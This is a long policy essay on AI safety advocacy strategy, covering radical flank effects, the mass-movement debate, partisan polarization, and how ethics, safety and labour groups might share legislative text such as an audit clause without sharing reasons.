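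There is some evidence from real protests that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation. But the study didn't randomly assign people to hear about the protests, so those who followed the news closely may have been warming to environmental groups anyway.

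The largest experiment found no such benefit for the moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 people in France who read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists and policies such as a carbon tax, and the less willing they were to join the movement.

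Other studies fall in between. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments on 178 Australian students and 511 Britons in which disruption hurt the activists but not the wider cause. Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, likewise found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their view of the goals. Vandeweerdt showed Britons real news stories about protests, and the early results match the paper's title, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. Radical tactics fairly reliably hurt the people who use them, but their effect on everyone else varies too much for a moderate group to count on it.

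### Does a demand for a pause make transparency look mild?

The experiments give safety advocates little reason to expect that groups calling for a pause will make a disclosure law such as SB 53 look modest, as advocates sometimes hope. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an essay by a safety advocate, classes advocates as "radicals" or "moderates" by how burdensome their proposals are, and counts PauseAI among the radicals. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development but forbids its members to break the law. In the climate experiment, this combination of radical demands and lawful tactics brought the moderate group no extra support.

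Legislators may react differently from the public. A senator who hears one group ask for a halt and another ask for published safety plans may settle on the plans as a compromise, even if the contrast doesn't improve voters' opinion of the second group. Nobody seems to have tested this, or to have run any radical flank experiment on AI organisations. The closest example is Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which it contrasted with the stricter mandates of SB 1047. But the same senator wrote both bills, and much else had changed by 2025.

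Some AI safety campaigners now use more confrontational tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes hunger strikes in 2025, including one by Michaël Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi thought a one-day protest would not put pressure on a company, and that campaigners had to come back every day and be "actually annoying". *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026. A hunger strike mainly harms the striker, so findings about roadblocks and vandalism may not apply to it.

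Violence is a greater danger to moderate groups. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack at once. In the experiments the moderate group had no connection with the violent one, but an opponent of AI regulation could use those messages to link PauseAI to the attack. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a co-author of the Just Stop Oil study, warns that violence can tarnish a whole movement.

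### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

The policy writer Anton Leicht gave that kind of association as one reason not to build a popular movement in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He accepts that moderates can benefit from radicals if the public sees them as clearly separate. He doubts this would happen in AI safety, where the same funders often support both and few outsiders can tell the groups apart.

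Leicht's main argument is that members rally round a specific demand and feel betrayed when leaders change it, but the right policy on AI keeps changing. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would have been defending an unworkable rule by 2025. Members also can't see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners moved from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but there is no such figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Leicht expects a safety movement to drift towards issues that rally people more easily, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies.

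Leicht also fears that organising a movement would make existing public support less credible. He thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the public anger was genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous year building a movement, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that anger as bought. He would prefer many narrow organisations, each speaking for a real constituency on its own issue, as Encode's young members do when they campaign against sexual images of children.

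Organisers dispute most of this. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, a condition meant to prevent the drift that Leicht expects. Rogers thinks experts underestimate the public. She says the climate movement can include lobbyists, shareholders and people who block roads because they all want to limit warming, but she is unsure whether AI groups could find a similar common goal. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined work in Parliament with popular support, although it took 20 years to win its first major law.

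Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for Humans First, called Leicht's view a kind of "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. He expects large protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Participation so far supports his prediction. A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, and PauseAI's largest protest, in London the month before, drew about 300. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

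But that petition also illustrates Leicht's worry. The people who signed it wanted to keep a building out of their town, and they succeeded without any company testing a model. A safety group that joins such a campaign gains allies, but they may not care about the next bill on audits.

His point about changing demands is persuasive for technical thresholds but less so for simple principles such as "independent testing before release", which would have made sense in 2023 and still does. His reading of the moratorium vote is also open to question, because many organisations had openly campaigned against the measure and senators still took the opposition seriously.

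Opponents have made the accusation he predicted. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative blog, Eastman (2026) attacked protests in San Francisco, at an OpenAI office in Bellevue and in Poland. The same month, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described a wave of online claims that people who warn about AI are running a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these claims, which had won over some politicians and even the White House. The targets included former employees and established organisations as well as protesters, so safety groups that avoid street protests would probably face the same charge.

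### Does partisan support spoil a popular cause?

Many safety advocates worry most about losing one of the two American parties. *Preventing AI safety politicization* warns that there would be little hope of lasting protection if either party turned completely against safety measures. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* cites climate change as a warning. Climate campaigners appealed to everyone's children and the whole planet, but the industries that stood to lose spent decades presenting the cause as left-wing, and the remedies resembled policies the left already wanted. On this view, a safety group that also takes up progressive causes makes it easier for the AI industry to present safety as left-wing.

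Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argued on 30 November that this fear is misplaced for an issue as popular and prominent as AI regulation. Lovely argues that backing a popular cause improves a politician's image without hurting the cause. His examples include President Trump's retreats on tariffs and over Minneapolis, both under fierce partisan attack. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars' licence plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him. Lovely concludes that donors should fund outreach to both sides, much as companies give to both parties, because persuading Trump to slow AI development will require reaching as many large audiences as possible.

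These examples show that partisan criticism can work, but Lovely chose them because the criticism worked. In the first two, Trump gave up policies that were already unpopular. Restricting an industry he has supported is a different request, and Lovely admits that it would be very hard to win if Trump thought it would hurt the stock market. The climate comparison also suggests that a cause can lose its broad appeal once a bill threatens particular companies and they start spending to oppose it.

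AI did not begin as a left-wing cause. In the control group of one 2024 experiment on election deception, 39% of Republicans wanted to halt AI development, compared with 28% of Democrats. To test Lovely's claim, a pollster could ask both parties' voters about the same measure before and after a well-known partisan endorses it. De Simone, who also wants a mass movement, told Transformer that campaigners must avoid the polarisation seen over climate change "at all costs".

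Separate appeals to each party, like the 2026 letters, partly avoid the dispute. They protect each group's reputation with its own side, but they will not stop a party from turning against the cause if its leaders and donors decide to.

### Did quarrels between the camps help industry?

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a member of the safety community, argues that technology companies gained while the ethics and safety camps fought. The article lists about thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta and around ten for IBM. It quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, who wanted less talk of "speculative future risks" and more of current problems. The author suspects that Meta had little interest in those problems and was happy to keep its critics fighting each other.

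Some ethics advocates make the reverse accusation about extinction warnings, and both sides can point to executives who use the other's language. But an executive may repeat an argument just because it is convenient, and thirty lobbyists would also have been formidable against a united opponent.

A researcher would need to find a decision that came out differently because of the quarrel to show that the quarrel itself helped. The best evidence would be company documents about encouraging the dispute, or statements from legislators and their staff that it had changed their position. Without such evidence, the researcher could compare bills that faced similar industry opposition, with and without a public quarrel between the camps. That comparison could still mislead, because advocates argue most about important bills, which companies also fight hardest. And if the camps could not have agreed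 on a stronger text, ending the quarrel would have changed little.

SB 1047 is the most promising case of separate campaigns hurting one another, because Newsom's reasons for vetoing it resembled some of the rights groups' arguments. But his reasons also resembled industry's arguments, so the veto doesn't show that the quarrel between the campaigns made the difference.

It is even harder to show that the quarrels *mainly* helped industry, because some of them may have improved the rules. Examples include ethics researchers' attack on the disclaimer clause in the EU's draft and the complaints that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Any such gains would have to be weighed against whatever the companies won.

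## How can groups share a text without sharing reasons?

Groups can back the same law for different reasons if they agree on what it should make companies do. A safety group may want developers to report accidents because an accident could be an early sign that people are losing control of a system. A union may want the same reports because its members work beside the system. When people agree on a specific action but disagree about the principles behind it, legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement. It works badly when the groups have agreed only on a phrase, because someone then has to decide what the phrase means.

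### Agreeing on the case but not the theory

The term "incompletely theorized agreement" comes from Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who wanted to explain how judges with opposed moral views manage to decide cases together. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of endangered species. People who want to protect them out of duty to nature, for ecological stability, or because an obscure species might yield a medicine can all support the same rule.

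Sunstein's best example is the US Sentencing Commission. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they had no evidence linking small changes in punishment to less crime. They gave up on a general theory and based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had already been giving. Sunstein admits that past practice may reflect ignorance or prejudice. The frontier AI laws in California and New York have a similar weakness, since legislators agreed largely on what the biggest developers were already doing.

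People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Sunstein counts this as incompletely theorized too, though he is more interested in agreement on particular results. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular. For advocates, that would mean discussing a reporting deadline before the future of humanity.

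One advantage of leaving out reasons is that people who lose an argument give up less. If a court decides a case on narrow grounds, the losing side can still hope that its larger beliefs will count in another case. Similarly, a civil rights group can endorse a testing clause without conceding that extinction is the main danger. Such an agreement could have helped the ethics researchers who rejected the 2023 pause letter while agreeing with several of its requests.

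The comparison with judges is limited because advocates can reject a shared text and write their own bill. A court has to decide the case in front of it, which pushes judges towards whatever they can agree on. Sunstein also thinks that judges should generally avoid grand theories, while campaigners and legislators are entitled to argue from them.

### Applying the idea to AI

Two AI policy researchers have proposed such agreements between people who worry about AI's near-term harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. Their proposal applies only when the underlying disagreement looks intractable for now and the practical problem is urgent. The researchers acknowledge that others may dispute whether these conditions hold. Some rights groups moved closer to safety advocates in 2026, so the disagreement may be less fixed than it seemed.

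The two researchers support their case with examples from three older technologies. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of nanotechnology, which may have reduced the field's political influence. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-missile systems maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals. They also built relationships with American officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

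These cases are better evidence for unity than for incompletely theorized agreement, because they provide little evidence about whether the experts who cooperated had different reasons. The missile scientists also had the advantage of joint opposition. The proposal also depends on a united community having much more influence than scattered groups, which research on lobbying supports only in some circumstances.

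The researchers suggest several subjects on which the two communities could cooperate, such as military AI, disinformation, and rules for publishing research that others could misuse. Activists and lawyers from both had already worked together on military AI for years. Two groups might both want to limit the publication of a powerful language model, one because criminals could use the model against vulnerable people and the other because it fears where open development of advanced AI will lead.

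They acknowledge that an agreement may break without warning if it skips the underlying dispute, because nobody has worked out which future questions it covers. It is also a stopgap, and by settling early on one policy the groups may end a discussion that would have led them all to prefer another. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on something as vague as "responsible development", because the groups would stop arguing about their differences without gaining a policy. They recommend agreeing on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme that names the tests a product must pass.

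### One audit clause, three audits

Suppose a state legislator proposes the following clause: "A developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its AI system, and must publish the results." A safety group backs it because of catastrophic risk, a civil rights group because of bias, and a union because of jobs. But the clause leaves details open, and if a company sells a large model that employers use to screen applicants and plan shifts, the three groups would want to fill in those details differently.

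| | Safety group | Civil rights group | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the auditor examine? | Whether the model can help make weapons or escape control | Whether it rejects some groups more often | Whether it cuts jobs or raises quotas |
| Who has to arrange the audit? | The developer | The developer and each employer | Each employer |
| When? | Before release, then yearly | Yearly, using real applicants | Before staff have to use it, then yearly |
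| Who should do it? | Specialists in AI security | Statisticians and experts on discrimination | Someone the workers trust |
| What should be published? | A summary without dangerous details | Rejection rates for each group | All findings about staffing |

The same model could pass one audit and fail the others. It might satisfy the safety group by refusing every request for help with a weapon. But it might also recommend 300 of every 1,000 white applicants for interview and only 180 of every 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants, a rate 40% lower. An employer that used it to plan shifts might have dismissed a quarter of its supervisors. If the clause does not specify what to examine, the company can choose the audit it expects to pass most cheaply.

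The three groups can still share much of the wording. All would want to bar an auditor from owning shares in the company or selling it other services. They would also want auditors to see any relevant record, employees to speak to auditors without fear of dismissal, and companies to face penalties for misleading auditors. They would want these rules for the same reason, that a company could otherwise buy itself a good report. Sunstein thinks people can share modest, practical reasons like this one when they disagree about almost everything else.

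The groups disagree again over scope, timing and publication. Some of this is easy to settle, because a law can keep details about weapons secret while requiring companies to publish rejection rates. Extending the duty from a few developers to thousands of employers is much harder, because it would create many new opponents. Illinois avoided that problem by auditing only large frontier developers. The audits check whether those developers follow their own safety frameworks, which gives the union and the civil rights group little.

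Researchers also disagree about what checking an AI system involves. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics researchers had developed audits for purposes such as detecting bias. Safety researchers relied more on risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Ethics researchers wanted explanations of a model's behaviour to hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to help prevent failures.

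### When a shared word hides a disagreement

The main objection to sharing a text without sharing reasons is that groups may sign the same words but understand them differently, which leads to disputes later. Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, calls such a coalition a conflationary alliance. It grows because people confuse several meanings of a word, and its members resist clarifying the word because that would split the alliance into smaller groups.

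Critch developed the idea from about thirty conversations between 2008 and 2018, in which he asked people what they meant by consciousness. He remembers 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Most people were surprised by others' answers, yet nearly all of them considered consciousness valuable. He took few notes and relied on memory, and some readers criticised him for drawing conclusions from such loose evidence. He suggested that "safety", "alignment" and "fairness" might work the same way but did not investigate them, so the idea is more a useful warning than an established finding about AI coalitions.

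Advocates can check whether signers read a text the same way by asking each of them to judge the same case. Suppose a company has audited its model for weapons risks but not for bias. The safety group would say the company had obeyed the law, and the civil rights group would say it had not, because they agreed on the word "audit" without agreeing on what an audit must cover. By contrast, all the groups in the left-right coalition that Gold described could tell whether the White House had published its security framework.

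The dispute over the audit clause could break out at three points. It might start during drafting, when a legislator's lawyer asks which systems the clause covers. When one safety group wrote model legislation, people kept asking which federal department would run its proposed office, and the group had to talk to officials before it could answer. The dispute might also start during enforcement, if a regulator that can afford to check ten audits a year picks the ten that concern weapons. Or it might start when companies offer to accept a strict weapons audit if legislators remove everything else. The safety group could accept that amendment and still truthfully say that the law requires audits.

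Safety advocates argued about this in February 2026, when PauseAI UK planned a protest with Pull the Plug, a new organisation focused mainly on present harms. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, Miller expected it to be the first coalition protest between AI activist groups. He observed that most people in AI safety support broad protests in theory but have misgivings when they meet the partners. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and demands about slowing frontier development to keep the two groups' messages distinct.

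One reader replied that conflationary alliances could backfire. Another thought talk of other harms got in the way of the urgent task, which was to make people understand that companies are trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. This reader believed the policies that would help most are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger. The same reader thought a coalition would make more sense if a good, politically feasible policy already existed and only lacked supporters. A third reader disliked Pull the Plug's call for citizens' assemblies with binding powers.

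The second reader's objection is the strongest of these. An incompletely theorized agreement can win support for an audit without anyone changing their mind about AI. But people who support a halt to frontier development because of job losses may stop supporting it once their jobs are protected. The objection is weaker for modest laws, which need a majority for a few months and don't require lasting changes in belief.

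Miller has answered a similar worry by pointing out that PauseAI's policy is in its name, which makes it harder to distort than a vague goal. He also thinks campaigners can say openly that they care mainly about extinction and still work with artists who have lost work to AI. That openness removes the confusion that a conflationary alliance depends on. But it doesn't settle what a clause requires, and a call to pause leaves open questions such as which models to stop and when to start again.

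### Legislators are often vague on purpose

Defenders of loose wording can reply that many good laws began with it. According to Sunstein, American legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only because they agreed on words such as "feasible" and "reasonable" and left others to work out the details. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" as crucial to writing constitutions.

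The reply is good, especially for a technology that changes quickly. A regulator can revise a list of audit tests every year, while a legislature may not return to the subject for a decade. Open wording can also help a group whose concern is unpopular today, because a later regulator might interpret "risk" more broadly than the legislators who voted for the law did.

But vague wording only postpones the argument until someone has to interpret the text, and the groups may have unequal influence at that stage. The EU's code of practice left discrimination off its compulsory list of risks, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk was broad enough to include it. A group that accepts a broad term should therefore ask who will interpret it. In the audit example, the civil rights group would be safer with a regulator that has experience of discrimination cases than with one that deals only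 with cybersecurity.

### Are there really two sides?

All of this assumes that each group has one fixed interest, but real advocates are less predictable. Bristow and colleagues argue that dividing them into an ethics camp and a safety camp is inaccurate and makes cooperation harder. People disagree about many separate questions, including whether open-source models are dangerous and whether anyone can slow the race between companies, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither camp. On both the political left and right, some people take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and others do not.

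The paper does describe real differences, the deepest of which is probably over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers tend to think about the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. A shared text can leave out these differences of principle, but they still affect which clause an organisation will fight for when it has two lobbyists and five bills to follow.

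Ordinary words can also cause confusion. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety problem for the people it harms. "Existential" can mean a threat to all humanity or to one community. Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, a general idea that many people share, and a conception, one detailed version of that idea. On this view, a rights advocate can support AI safety as a concept while rejecting the particular philosophy behind much safety research. Critch would worry that this flexibility could cause confusion. Both views can be right, because a broad word may help two groups start talking and still be a poor basis for a statute.

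Bristow and colleagues suggest that people become "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right. They also recommend testing disputed claims and building institutions in which separate departments handle separate concerns. The last suggestion suits the audit example. One law could assign catastrophic risk to a security agency and bias to a civil rights agency, so that neither has to decide which matters more.

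Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh keep the two labels for convenience and describe four ways of handling the tension between them. In *radical confrontation*, people mainly try to discredit the other side, which can expose hidden assumptions but often turns into personal attacks and drives newcomers away. *Disengagement* means refusing to discuss the dispute, which keeps the peace but leaves stereotypes in place. In *compartmentalized coexistence*, the two sides share a conference or divide up the work without examining how their concerns interact, so problems that involve both may get no attention.

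They prefer *critical bridging*, in which people map their disagreements openly and look for specific problems to work on together, such as designing an evaluation method. An incompletely theorized agreement instead lets people leave the dispute alone. The audit example suggests that a coalition needs some of each. The groups can ignore their disagreement about extinction, but before they sign, they should discuss what an auditor will examine.

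The two fields have a fair amount of common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both study, including poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The fields' language has also become more similar over time, though researchers' use of AI writing tools may explain part of that. The evidence covers only titles and abstracts, and one person sorted the papers. Groups that share a topic may also still disagree on the wording of a clause, as the word "audit" shows. They acknowledge that they set aside conflicts in which the two sides want incompatible things, and that compromise can dilute regulation where confrontation might have done more good.

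### Three ways to build the agreement

A shared floor suits groups that agree on the procedure but want different audits. They could promise to oppose any bill without independent auditors, full access to records and published findings, while each campaigns for its own tests. The September 2026 letter that ARI published took roughly this form, though it did not specify what auditors should examine. A floor is easy to negotiate, but it protects only the terms it includes. The union might use its influence to defend an auditor's independence and end up with a law that never mentions jobs. A floor can also force its members to oppose a bill that most of them privately support.

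Groups can also back a single bill that contains a clause for each of them. Such a bill could require developers to conduct a weapons audit, employers who screen applicants to conduct a bias audit, and any employer to report on staffing before introducing an AI system. Each group gets a specific requirement without having to pretend that the clauses serve a single purpose. SB 1047, which included a public computing cluster, was partly a deal of this kind.

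The drawback of a package is that it attracts the opponents of every clause, and a single veto defeats every clause. Legislators may also remove one group's clause to save the rest. Suppose the civil rights group's own bill has a 20% chance of becoming law and the package has a 40% chance. The group gains by joining only if its clause has a better than even chance of surviving the amendments, because half of 40% is 20%. Before signing, the group would want to know whether its partners will withdraw their support if its clause is removed. They may refuse to promise this, because the promise would put their own clauses at risk.

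The least demanding arrangement is mutual non-opposition, in which each group pursues its own bill and agrees not to attack the others'. The safety group would not call bias audits a distraction, and the civil rights group would not dismiss weapons tests as science fiction. The groups need no common text, and their opponents get no hostile quotes to use against them. But staying silent about a bill does not win it votes in a legislature, and the agreement can also suppress useful criticism. A privacy group that had promised not to oppose SB 1047 would have had to break its word or keep quiet about the bill's rules on customer records. The promise therefore needs an exception for clauses that directly harm a member's cause, and the groups may disagree about when the exception applies.

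### Whom each group answers to

Even a well-designed agreement may fail because the groups involved are not free to sign it. An advocate who had worked on coordination among American safety groups said the effort had been "somewhat helpful" but that organisations have different funders, principles and interests. Sharing their plans did not lead them to choose a single policy. If agreement is hard for groups that already share a fear of catastrophe, it will be harder still for a safety institute and a union. A colleague in the same discussion said that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions. This is the reverse of the situation Sunstein describes, and in that case moving to particulars makes agreement harder.

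Compromise also creates different problems for each organisation. A union's leaders have to explain to members why they gave up a staffing report in return for a weapons test. A research charity may be able to spend its money on studies but not on much lobbying, so it can publish evidence for audits more easily than it can campaign for a particular bill. A funder that supports work on catastrophic risk may see little reason to pay for six months of negotiations about hiring software.

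Money also affects trust between the camps. Bristow and colleagues note that some safety advocates dispute the ethics side's complaint about lost funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funders as an open question and ask whether some kinds of funding reward confrontation over cooperation. A foundation could test this fairly cheaply by giving a civil rights group and a safety group separate grants to draft one audit clause together, so that neither depends on the other's donor.
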